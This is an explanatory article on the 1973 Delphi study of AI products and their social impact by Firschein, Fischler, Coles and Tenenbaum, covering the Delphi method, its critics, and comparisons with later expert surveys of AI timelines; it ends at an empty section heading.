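# The 1973 Delphi study of artificial intelligence and society by Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum

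## Why AI researchers ran a forecasting study in 1973

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) surveyed experts on artificial intelligence (AI) about what the field would produce, when, and how it would affect society. They reported the results in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory in Palo Alto, California. L. Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked nearby at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park.

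Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum first mapped the areas of AI and listed products that progress in those areas might bring. A "product" was a hypothetical AI system that an expert could put a date on. They then asked experts for two dates per product. The prototype date was the year an expert expected a first working version, and the commercial date was the year the expert expected the product to be on sale or in ordinary use. The experts also judged whether the products' applications and their consequences for society were possible and whether they were desirable.

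Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum ran the study because computer applications were growing more sophisticated and more influential, which made it important to understand both the capabilities and the limits of machine intelligence. They wrote that machines were "still remote" from an intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

### The Delphi method

To collect the judgments, they ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute in Santa Monica, had developed the method as a substitute for committees. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) wrote that they hoped to avoid specious persuasion, people's reluctance to abandon opinions they have stated publicly, and the pull of the majority. The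 experts, called the panel, therefore never debate face to face.

In each round of a Delphi study, the organisers send the panel a questionnaire, collect the answers and report back a summary. They ask anyone whose predicted date is far from the others to explain why, and share those reasons with the whole panel in the next questionnaire. Gordon and Helmer expected this to make experts consider points they had overlooked or dismissed.

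The summary usually consists of two figures. The median date splits the answers into an earlier half and a later half. The interquartile range spans the middle half of the answers and shows how far the experts disagree. Here is an invented example in which seven experts predict when a machine will be able to fold laundry.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median date | Interquartile range |
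|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1976 | 1978 | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 2000 | 2020 | 1985 | 1978–2000 |
| Round 2 | 1980 | 1982 | 1983 | 1986 | 1988 | 1992 | 2020 | 1986 | 1982–1992 |

When the seven answers are put in order, the median is the fourth and the interquartile range runs from the second to the sixth. After round 1, the organisers report both figures and G's reason for answering 2020, which is that no mechanical hand can cope with limp cloth. This worries A, B and C, who move their dates later, and D adds a year. E and F see that their dates are much later than the group's and move them earlier. The median shifts by one year, and the interquartile range shrinks from 22 years to 10.

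G has not changed their answer and has no effect on either figure. The summary would be the same if G had answered "never". This makes the median convenient for questions on which a few experts expect nothing to happen, but a lone dissenter can influence the result only through the reasons that the organisers pass on. The narrower range shows closer agreement among the seven experts, who could still be wrong about the year.

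### Earlier Delphi studies of computing

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for their study, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds about two months apart. On average, a panel completed 14.5 questionnaires per round, so each forecast date came from a small group.

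The item closest to AI changed meaning during the study. At first the organisers asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. They then replaced this with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, for which the automation panel gave a median date of 1995 and an interquartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions in printed English, perhaps with diagrams, which is a much lower requirement than the original one. The median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed from 40 years to 16 (1984–2000). Gordon and Helmer gave this as an example of the effect they had hoped clearer wording would have. But because the wording changed, nobody can tell how much of the new agreement came from experts learning from one another and how much from a more precise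 question.

The automation panel expected widespread automatic decision-making in management by 1979, with a range of 1977 to 1997. For a direct link between a human brain and a computer, the science panel's median was 2020, with "never" as the upper end of the range, and the automation panel's was 2010, with an upper end of 2600. When the organisers repeated a question, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths of the original. Ranges were wider for events expected further in the future, and on average a range was about as long as the expected wait for the event.

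Gordon and Helmer went beyond forecasting dates, as the 1973 study later did. Almost everyone on their automation panel thought that unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The panel proposed ten remedies and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and probability. Retraining displaced workers scored well on desirability and probability. The panel rated laws to protect household and service jobs from automation as ineffective, undesirable and improbable.

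IBM applied the method to its own market. *Study of Advanced Applications* (Wylie, 1971) describes a study the company ran with GUIDE, an association of organisations that used data processing. Over four questionnaires, a panel from GUIDE's member firms and IBM identified 134 future applications of computers, of which 108 went through the full process. The panel members also rated their own expertise on each application, a refinement Gordon and Helmer had recommended after their experience at RAND.

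Wylie's summary of the results includes some bold predictions about AI. By 1985, factories would use robots with the sensing and handling abilities of humans, and computers would do creative engineering design. The forecast for home terminals was far more cautious, with just over one family in a hundred expected to have one by that year. The panel's members, though, knew computing mainly from buying, running or selling it. The 1973 study added a panel of AI researchers, who judged products that came from their own research areas.

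### The field in 1972 and 1973

Coles also edited the newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on artificial intelligence, and his issues show what the field could do in the months around the study. In the October 1972 issue, he placed the best chess program at about 1500 on the US Chess Federation's scale. A master needed 2200, and Bobby Fischer, who had just won the world championship, was rated 2824. Coles attributed the gap to abstraction, generalisation and learning, which chess programs still lacked. He also reported the mathematician I. J. Good's forecast that once a program could beat the world champion, a machine superior to people in all aspects of thought would be no more than five years away.

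Even much simpler tasks were hard. At a computer conference in December 1972, Robert Balzer of the University of Southern California gave the same exercise to the speakers on three AI programming languages. Three blocks, A, B and C, lie at random on a table. The top of C has left, middle and right positions, and it can hold both A and B only if neither is in the middle. The program must find the best sequence of moves that puts both blocks on C, and it must work out for itself that the middle is a bad place. Coles reported that the full solutions were far from trivial. One researcher said afterwards that he did not think "we REALLY understand very much about problems of this sort". Some in the audience hoped that a better theory would remove the complexity, but Coles thought it was inherent in the problem.

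Robots had reached a similar stage. The University of Edinburgh's machine, Freddy, could sort a heap of toy parts and assemble a toy in about an hour and a half. Progress in automatic theorem proving looked worse, at least to John Laski of the University of Essex. He argued in SIGART's newsletter for April 1973 that it had reached a plateau an order of magnitude below what was needed to prove computer programs correct, though he admitted he was exaggerating.

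The United States spent only about $6 million a year on AI research, according to an Allen Hammond article in *Science* that Coles reprinted in SIGART's newsletter for August 1973. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided $4.5 million, most of it for work on robots and natural language at a few large centres, and the National Science Foundation provided $1.5 million. Japan had begun an eight-year, $100 million national programme on the recognition of characters, pictures, objects and speech. After two researchers from SRI and Stanford toured Japanese laboratories, Coles thought it quite possible that Japan would overtake the United States in robot hardware within a few years.

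In Britain, funding for AI was in dispute. In early 1972 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill began a review of the field for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the British work. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and the building of robots, which he saw as a poor bridge between the other two. He was cautiously hopeful about the first two but thought robots had little future, and he even wondered whether the men who built them were compensating for their inability to give birth. The Council held the report back for more than a year and published it in the spring of 1973. By then Edinburgh, the largest British AI centre, was losing its main source of support. Hammond attributed this partly to Lighthill's criticisms.

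AI researchers answered that Lighthill, an outsider who had spent two months on the survey, had described the field wrongly. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) replied that robots were tools for testing theories of intelligence, whatever their practical uses. John McCarthy of Stanford pointed out that nobody knew any mechanism that could coordinate sight and movement as well as animals do, and considered the search for one a valid intellectual goal. Eleven American scientists wrote to the Council's chairman that Edinburgh's work was comparable with that of the leading US projects. In these replies the researchers defended AI as a science but said little about what it would deliver or when, which left them open to criticism. They conceded to Hammond that nobody had evaluated the field as a whole for some years, and they feared that budget-cutters would use Lighthill's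 report to end their funding.

### From a newsletter notice to a conference paper

Coles announced the forecasting project in the October 1972 issue of the newsletter, as a major undertaking for the coming year. It was probably not a reply to Lighthill, whose report he first wrote about in an editorial of 28 March 1973, as something that had recently come to his attention. The San Francisco Bay Area chapters of SIGART, the World Future Society, and the Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had agreed to work together on a "Delphi-type questionnaire". They wanted to establish the relative probabilities of specific technical achievements and their consequences for society. Coles suggested sending the questionnaire round the country through the newsletter or over the ARPA network, the computer network that linked the main research centres,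 and he invited readers to help design it.

The notice almost certainly marks the start of the project that led to the paper, since Coles was involved in both and the paper's two concerns closely match the announced aim. The paper, however, names two laboratories instead of three societies. Coles promised more news in later issues but did not mention the project again in his editorials for December 1972, April 1973 or August 1973.

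A dispute in the United States is more likely than the Lighthill report to have prompted the study. In May 1972 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published an article in *Science* on the impact of computers on society, much of it unfavourable to AI. Weizenbaum told Coles that the article had drawn more than 250 letters, only three or four of them from computer scientists. Of those few, only Coles's was seriously critical. *Science* printed it in November. Coles remarked that the journal often took four or five months to publish such letters, so he had probably written his before he announced the questionnaire. In a December editorial he asked SIGART's members to join the debate. He also relayed predictions that a complete computer on a chip would cost between $1 and $10 before 1980, and asked what such hardware would mean for AI.

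The call for papers for the Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-73) listed "Social Consequences of A.I." as the last of ten subject areas. It required complete manuscripts by 15 February 1973, about four months after the announcement, and the October issue had reached its readers late. Gordon and Helmer's four rounds had taken from June 1963 to January 1964, so Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum had to work faster, run fewer rounds, or finish after submitting, since final copy was not due until 15 June.

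The conference received about 150 papers and met at Stanford University from 20 to 23 August 1973. Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum presented their paper on the first day. The *Proceedings of the Third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1973) list it in a session on the applications and implications of AI, after two papers on chemistry, one on what a master-level chess program would need, and one on computer-aided teaching. It was the only paper in the session about society at large.

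## Getting dates from experts and checking them against events

Firschein and colleagues derived their list of products from a division of AI into research areas. This made it harder to miss a whole branch of the field, but it also tied the list to branches that already existed. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a warning about this from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon wrote in 1963 that people who extrapolate from past trends predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

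Organisers can also let the panel write the list. *A ten-year Delphi forecast in the electronics industry* describes a procedure that begins with an open-ended questionnaire asking panel members to propose future events. This can bring in ideas the organisers had not thought of, but it takes an extra questionnaire, and the 1973 study had a conference deadline.

### Why they asked about products

Firschein, Fischler, Coles and Tenenbaum probably asked about products because simpler applications were already affecting people, while human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, seemed far off.

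It is also easier to tell whether a product has arrived than whether human-level AI has. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". It is unclear what he was predicting because, as Muehlhauser points out, he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Even so, people often quote the prediction as a failed forecast of human-level AI.

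Chess provides another reason to treat the two kinds of forecast separately. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. I. J. Good's forecast therefore implied that a machine superior to people in all aspects of thought would exist by 2002, but none did.

An expert's forecast for a specific product can still be too broad to be useful. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take between five and 500 years. A year later he reportedly gave the same range for domestic robots.

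### Why they asked for two dates

The date of a prototype depends mainly on research, while the date of a commercial product also depends on cost, reliability and demand. If the organisers had asked for a single date, some experts might have pictured a laboratory demonstration and others a product on sale. The spread of answers would then have reflected different readings of the question as well as disagreement about AI.

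Two dates also make it possible to estimate the delay between laboratory and market, but subtracting one median from the other can give the wrong answer. Suppose three experts give these dates for a product:

| Expert | Prototype date | Commercial date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1975 | 1990 | 15 years |
| B | 1980 | 1982 | 2 years |
| C | 1985 | 1987 | 2 years |
| Median | 1980 | 1987 | 2 years |

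The median dates are seven years apart, but two of the three experts expect a delay of only two years. To find the typical delay, the organisers have to calculate the delay each expert expects and then take the median of those delays.

The commercial date also needs a careful definition. R1, a program that helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The company used R1 routinely in its own business but did not sell it, so an expert who took "commercial" to mean "on sale" would not have counted it.

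### The panel and the rounds

The AI experts on the panel knew the technical obstacles well, but they had a stake in the field's reputation, and many probably knew less about manufacturing costs and customers. Their prototype dates therefore deserve more trust than their commercial dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which used a Delphi study to set research priorities, sought mainly people with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. A mixed panel might have suited the 1973 study better, with AI researchers dating the prototypes and people from industry dating the commercial products.

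*A ten-year Delphi forecast in the electronics industry* states that reliable results require 10 to 15 experts in a given field. A study of all of AI would need more, because a specialist in computer vision may know little about language. If 15 experts were split evenly among five areas, each product would be judged by only three specialists in its area.

Extra rounds give experts more chances to reconsider, but they take time and some panelists may leave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both as traditional limitations of the method and describes a recent version supported by generative AI. Departures can also distort the results. If the experts with unusual dates are the most likely to quit, the interquartile range shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind.

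The abstract of the 1973 paper does not give the panel size, response rate, number of rounds, product names or dates, and neither do the later accounts. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reproduces a table from page 116 of the paper, but the table's figures appear to come from a separate 1972 poll about human-level AI, so they cannot be used as the panel's product forecasts.

### How to score a forecast

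Another of Simon's predictions shows how much a score can depend on what counts as success. In a 1957 talk, he said a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (by 1967).

| What counts as success | Year it happened | Actual year minus forecast year |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world champion in a match | 1997, Deep Blue | 30 years |
| A program on sale to the public does so | 2006, Deep Fritz | 39 years |
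| A computer holds the official title | Has not happened | No figure yet |

IBM built Deep Blue for the purpose, so 1997 resembles a prototype date. Deep Fritz, which beat Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, was software that anyone could buy, so that year is closer to a commercial date. Simon was too early on every reading, but using the commercial date instead of the prototype date adds nine years to his error.

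Simon's forecast has no interquartile range because it came from one person. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel produced a final range for its IQ-test machine that ended in 2000, with a median of 1990. No machine could pass the test by the end of 2000, so the actual year fell outside the range and the median was at least 11 years too early.

Each expert may have been very unsure of the date they gave, so a miss like this does not show that they were overconfident. To test their confidence, the organisers would have had to ask for probabilities, such as the chance that a product would exist by 1990.

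Scoring a panel's dates for many products tests its forecasting better than scoring one date, but the results are not independent. If the panel underestimates the difficulty of recognising speech, its dates for a dictation machine, a telephone assistant and a robot that takes spoken orders will probably all be too early, and a single misjudgment will look like three mistakes.

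## Asking experts about social impact, and what critics replied

Besides asking the panel for dates, Firschein and colleagues asked how possible and desirable each product's uses and consequences were. They described some of the answers, and how they had run the study, in *Intelligent machines are on the way*, a 1974 article for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

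They started with a list of 21 products and took it to a workshop of the San Francisco chapter of the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics society, one of the three societies in Coles's original announcement. They asked the participants to advise the board of a fictional company, International Artificial Intelligence Products, which had hired some of the best people in the field and had to decide what to make. The participants considered whether each product was feasible, how the company might market it and how it might affect society.

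The Delphi study ran alongside the workshop. Its panel of 41 AI experts answered three rounds of questions, which took each expert about five hours.

### What the panel thought might happen

The article includes drawings of nine products that the researchers expected to exist as prototypes between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. The captions, based partly on the panel's answers, describe in words how likely the consequences are, from probable to doubtful.

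| Product | Consequence | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that takes shopping orders by voice | Some workers lose their jobs | Probable |
| Automatic medical diagnostician | Doctors' roles and training change | Likely |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Secretaries lose their jobs or do different work | Very possible |
| Industrial robot that can see | Production workers lose their jobs | Possible |
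| Universal game player | The public takes more interest in intellectual games | Possible |
| Universal game player | Games draw people away from television | Somewhat doubtful |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | People live much longer | Doubtful |

Job losses came up more often than any other harm, and the researchers called the displacement of production workers a potentially serious economic and social problem. A system that recognised people by voice, fingerprints or face would help secure buildings and business transactions, but there was "apprehension" that governments would use it to monitor individuals.

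The researchers did not print desirability scores or the spread of the answers in the article, so the table shows which way the panel leaned but not how evenly the experts were divided.

The study also raised the concern that machines offering care, conversation and companionship might reduce contact between people, though the researchers were unsure what would follow from that. Fewer people might make the important decisions, and everyone might come to depend completely on machines to forecast the weather and the economy. A more immediate danger was that some mobile robots in laboratories were already fast and powerful enough to injure someone.

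The researchers suggested a review board, like those for safety and ethics in medicine, which could recommend laws, set standards and propose safety guidelines for robots. Its members could come from the AI community, with legal and political advisers where necessary. That would have left AI researchers largely in charge of judging their own field. In the 1964 RAND study, Gordon and Helmer had already reported almost complete acceptance that automation would require regulation.

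### Why nobody can check a desirability rating

A claim that a consequence is "possible" is hard to prove wrong. Even if every secretary had kept their job, it could still have been true in 1973 that they might lose it. A probability and a deadline would have made the judgment testable.

Setting a deadline does not make a desirability rating testable. Suppose a panel calls automatic identification desirable because it will prevent fraud, and ten years later fraud has fallen but the police also use the system to track political opponents. Two people can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the system was desirable.

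The rating also depends on who gives it. A shop owner may welcome a machine that takes orders by telephone, while the assistants it replaces may not. AI experts could judge better than either whether the machine would work, but they had no special authority on how to weigh the owner's savings against the assistants' lost wages.

The median can also be a misleading summary of the ratings. In the laundry example, the expert with the extreme date had no effect on it, but when people split into two camps over values, one person can reverse it. Suppose seven people rate a consequence from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable). Three answer 1 and four answer 5, so the median is 5. If one person switches from 5 to 1, the median drops to 1. The interquartile range is more informative because it runs from 1 to 5 in both cases, which shows the split.

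Feedback between rounds also works differently for values. If most of the panel expects a later date, an expert has some reason to suspect they have missed an obstacle. Majority approval of a product is much weaker evidence that the product is good. An expert might still have a sound reason to change their rating, for instance if a colleague points out a harm they had overlooked, but the argument should persuade them, not the size of the majority.

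### Limits, dignity and power

The organisers of IJCAI-73 scheduled a public evening discussion for two days after the four researchers presented their paper there. Its subject was how much of human intelligence computers could and should equal or exceed. The organisers named Louis Fein, a computer consultant, as moderator and announced Edward Fredkin and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT and Terry Winograd of Stanford among the participants. The discussion was to cover emotional as well as intellectual faculties, and which kinds of intelligent behaviour it might be unethical to imitate.

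A rating scale is a poor way to express that kind of objection. Someone who believes that no machine should sentence a prisoner can only give the lowest score, which the organisers combine with everyone else's. In a discussion, that person can argue for a ban and others have to answer.

Fein was already a critic of the field. In their *Spectrum* article, the four researchers cited his 1964 piece, "The artificial intelligentsia", in acknowledging the view that AI had made little recent progress. Weizenbaum used the same label for AI researchers in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which condemned them for failing to question their effect on humanity. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* says that histories of criticism from inside the field have focused on Weizenbaum as a lone heretic. The Delphi study and the public discussion are evidence that other researchers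 were asking about social effects by 1973, although their questions were milder than Weizenbaum's condemnation.

Rob Kling of the University of California, Irvine, responded to the conference in *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), published in SIGART's October newsletter. He described a "timely burst of attention" to social concerns, with three sessions on the funding, applications and impact of AI as well as the Delphi paper.

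Kling's references suggest he was interested in power. He cited his own memo on urban data systems and "shifts of power", an article by Robert Alford on the political economy of health care, and one by Anthony Downs on what cities would really gain from information systems. He also listed "The Machine Stops", a story about people who depend on a machine for everything, but mistakenly credited it to H. G. Wells instead of E. M. Forster.

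The four researchers had mentioned that fewer people might end up making decisions, but they did not say who. Kling later surveyed research on computing in organisations, and AcaWiki's *Social Analyses of Computing* summarises his findings. Much of the early writing was speculative, but Whisler had already found in 1970 that automation had centralised decision-making in insurance firms. Other researchers found that employers at first moved workers whose jobs were automated into different roles, but began laying such workers off in the 1970s.

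The philosopher Margaret Boden discussed medical diagnosis in a paper collected by Trappl and Vasko (1983), in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*. If nurses and general practitioners could use a diagnostic program, she argued, specialists might lose some of their standing and the public might depend less on experts. Boden saw advantages in that, but thought it dangerous to replace professional advice with programs that were inadequate or that nobody properly understood. The 1973 panel's judgment that doctors' roles would change is compatible with all these outcomes. Specialists, nurses and patients could all accept that judgment but rate the change's desirability differently, depending on who gained from it.

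The contents of the December 1973 SIGART Newsletter (1973) include no reply to Kling. Coles did report on a debate about computers and the mind, held at Berkeley on 25 October. Two speakers disagreed about whether highly intelligent machines would lessen people's dignity. Donald MacKay, a professor of communication at the University of Keele, said that his self-esteem would not suffer even if his opponent, Seymour Papert of MIT, turned out to be an android. Papert wondered how society as a whole would react, but ran out of time to develop the point. A panel of experts would find Papert's question harder to answer than one about their own reactions, because they can report their own feelings much more reliably than they can predict everyone else's.

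### Sackman's attack on the Delphi method

In April 1974 RAND, whose researchers had invented the Delphi method, published *Delphi Assessment*, a severe criticism of it (Sackman, 1974). Sackman drew on about 150 Delphi studies and compared usual practice with professional standards for questionnaires and for experiments on people. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended that companies and governments stop using it until experiments had shown that it worked.

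Sackman objected that organisers asked vague questions, accepted snap judgments on complex issues and had no systematic way of deciding who was an expert. He cited considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. He also thought the word "expert" gave the results prestige, though nobody had tested whether they deserved it.

Sackman's most damaging charge was that Delphi produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". An expert who sees the group's median may move towards it because of a good argument, or to avoid defending an unusual answer. The interquartile range narrows either way. He wanted organisers to test their results against independent evidence instead of relying on agreement.

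He acknowledged that he had not read everything published on Delphi or compared it systematically with other forecasting methods. He wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

Defenders of Delphi believed that anonymity, statistical summaries and repeated rounds with feedback led to genuine agreement and valid results. The method was also cheap and simple. Sackman answered that these advantages were worthless if the results could not be trusted. That is too harsh when no tested method exists, and in 1973 nobody had a proven way to predict when a robot tutor would appear. Sackman wanted social scientists to design more rigorous questionnaires, which would measure experts' opinions better but could not supply knowledge the experts lacked.

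### Which objections apply to the 1973 study

The four researchers took more care over wording than those in the typical study Sackman described. They tried a draft of the questionnaire on experts at SRI and on Delphi specialists at two other organisations, and changed both the questions and the product list as a result. But they still had to define several products more precisely during the study. Any agreement that developed may therefore be partly due to clearer wording, as with Gordon and Helmer's IQ-test machine.

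The complaint about snap judgments looks fair. If the panel considered all 21 products on the first list, five hours came to about 14 minutes per product, or less than five minutes per round. An expert had to estimate two dates and judge a set of applications and consequences in that time. The researchers also admitted in IEEE Spectrum that some experts disagreed with the approach, did not think revising the questionnaire was worth the effort, and answered half-heartedly.

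The researchers also had trouble identifying the real experts. They asked panel members to rate their own expertise, and the ratings clustered around "moderately expert", apparently because true experts were modest and novices were not. In a hypothetical case, an expert who deserves a weight of 5 gives a consequence a 20% chance, and a novice who deserves a weight of 1 gives it an 80% chance. The correctly weighted average is 30%, but if both rate themselves 3, it rises to 50%. The researchers tried to correct for this with a technique developed by Andrew Lipinski of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Menlo Park, but did not think there was any valid way to overcome it.

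It is harder to say how much of the panel's agreement came from group pressure, because the 1974 article doesn't compare the first and last rounds or include the reasons the experts gave. The comparison would show how much the experts changed their answers, and the reasons would help explain why.

Later events can provide the independent evidence Sackman wanted for the panel's predicted dates, but not for its desirability ratings. For the ratings, it matters more whether the panel resembled the people who would live with the products, and the 41 AI experts did not. If Sackman was right that laypeople often give the same answers as experts, the researchers would have lost little by also inviting secretaries, patients and factory workers.

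Sackman conceded that Delphi might be useful as an informal way of exploring a problem. The four researchers valued their own study partly for that reason. To write the questionnaire, they had to examine what AI could do, imagine products, and revise their list of products until they were satisfied with it. They found that this forced them to confront many of the field's basic problems.

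## Comparing the study with other expert surveys of AI

Six months before IJCAI-73, Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh published the results of a simpler survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). The survey, conducted in 1972, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, when AI would produce significant industrial spin-offs, and when AI and brain research would begin to help each other. Michie did not say who ran the poll.

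Michie showed the answers only as a graph, but the Delphi paper contains a table of what appear to be the same results. From that table, Muehlhauser calculated that 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so some who chose 50 years may have thought 35 years more likely.

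Most of the scientists thought that success in AI would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. They were more divided on the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie gave no probabilities for these words, so two people who both put the risk at 5% could have chosen different ones.

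Michie reported 67 participants, but Grace reported 63 respondents. Michie's figures on takeover covered only "those replying" to that question, so people could evidently skip questions, and four of them probably skipped the one about human-level AI. The median would still be 50 years if all four had chosen the shortest wait or all four the longest.

### How one poll became two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, later paid for a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. The compilers listed Michie's poll and, separately, a survey by Firschein and Coles. Grace concluded that the second entry probably duplicated the first by accident, because the Delphi paper mentions Michie's poll. Firschein and Coles's own panel had predicted dates for products.

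Counting a whole poll as one prediction matters more than the duplicate does. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a corrected version of the collection, with six predictions from before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. The table below shows the effect of adding Michie's poll to them.

| How to count the poll | Total predictions | Predictions of 50 years or more | Share |
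|---|---|---|---|
| Once, using its median | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Twice, by mistake | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| As 63 separate people | 69 | 46 | 67% |

Counting the poll once makes early forecasters look overwhelmingly optimistic, even though two-thirds of the people in the combined group expected to wait at least 50 years. They look a little more cautious if the poll is counted twice.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, deleted the duplicates and the survey summaries from the collection. It considered a survey median too different from one person's public statement to belong in the same list. These deletions and other corrections reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65.

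The group also calculated that six predictions had only a 1.6% chance of all falling below the collection's 30-year median by luck (½ to the sixth power). This assumes that the predictions were independent, which is doubtful. For example, when Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", he added that he believed Herbert Simon and his colleagues agreed.

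### Were early AI researchers too optimistic?

Grace used Michie's poll to challenge the idea that AI researchers have always expected success in about twenty years. The poll's median estimate was 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years in almost all later surveys. Grace concluded that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the field's first years but soon moved to views close to modern ones.

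Muehlhauser thought hype about AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerated how much there was. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also noted that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, possibly because sceptics had less reason to write one.

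AI Impacts found some support for that explanation when it compared surveys with public statements by similar people. The dates in about half the surveys were later than those in the statements, typically by around a decade, and the dates in the rest were roughly the same.

Michie's poll is good evidence that most researchers in 1972 did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, but weaker evidence that they were good forecasters. The 20-year and 50-year answers meant 1992 and 2022, and no machine had the full range of an adult's intelligence by either date, so every forecast was too early except those of the 42% who expected a longer wait.

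Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged the whole record more harshly in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, writing that predicted dates were "all over the map" and that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts. They used the MIRI collection before AI Impacts corrected it. One duplicate among 95 entries can hardly explain such a broad result, but AI Impacts did not repeat the analysis with the corrected data.

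### What later surveys asked

Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey about human-level AI from before 2005, but there have been many since. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

Two more recent projects make better comparisons with the Delphi study because they also asked about narrower achievements and social effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*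 (2026) covers the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026.

| Survey | What participants dated | Form of answer | Participants | Did they see the group's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Human-level AI, industrial spin-offs, links with brain research | A choice of waiting times | 67 computer scientists | No sign of it |
| Firschein and colleagues, 1973 | Hypothetical products | Prototype and commercial dates | 41 AI experts | Yes, between rounds |
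| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 39 tasks, four occupations, human-level AI | Years paired with probabilities | 2,778 AI researchers | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Human-level AI, progress on software tasks | Years and probabilities | 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth surveys, plus the public | Only if they looked up published results |

The 39 tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues are the closest modern equivalent of the 1973 products. They include folding laundry and building a website that processes payments. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The date a task becomes feasible is therefore close to a prototype date, and they did not ask for a commercial date.

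Each expert was asked about only four tasks to keep the questionnaire short, but this still produced around 250 estimates per task. The experts gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

### Dates and probabilities

Grace and colleagues asked each expert for three pairs of a year and a probability per question, to find out how sure the expert was. Someone might give human-level AI a 10% chance within five years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 100. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

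The answers depended heavily on the wording. The combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years among participants who were given probabilities and asked for years, but in 34 years among those who were given years and asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, a very similar achievement, the 50% date was 69 years later, in 2116. Asking for probabilities shows how uncertain experts are, but it does not remove the problem Gordon and Helmer had with their IQ-test machine.

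LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and defined it differently. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much as human labour, but it has to be commercially available. A forecast for such a system is more like a commercial date than a prototype date.

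The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median year for that agreement, if it happened, was 2050. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%) rather than 50%, and would not reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

### Who answered, and what they saw

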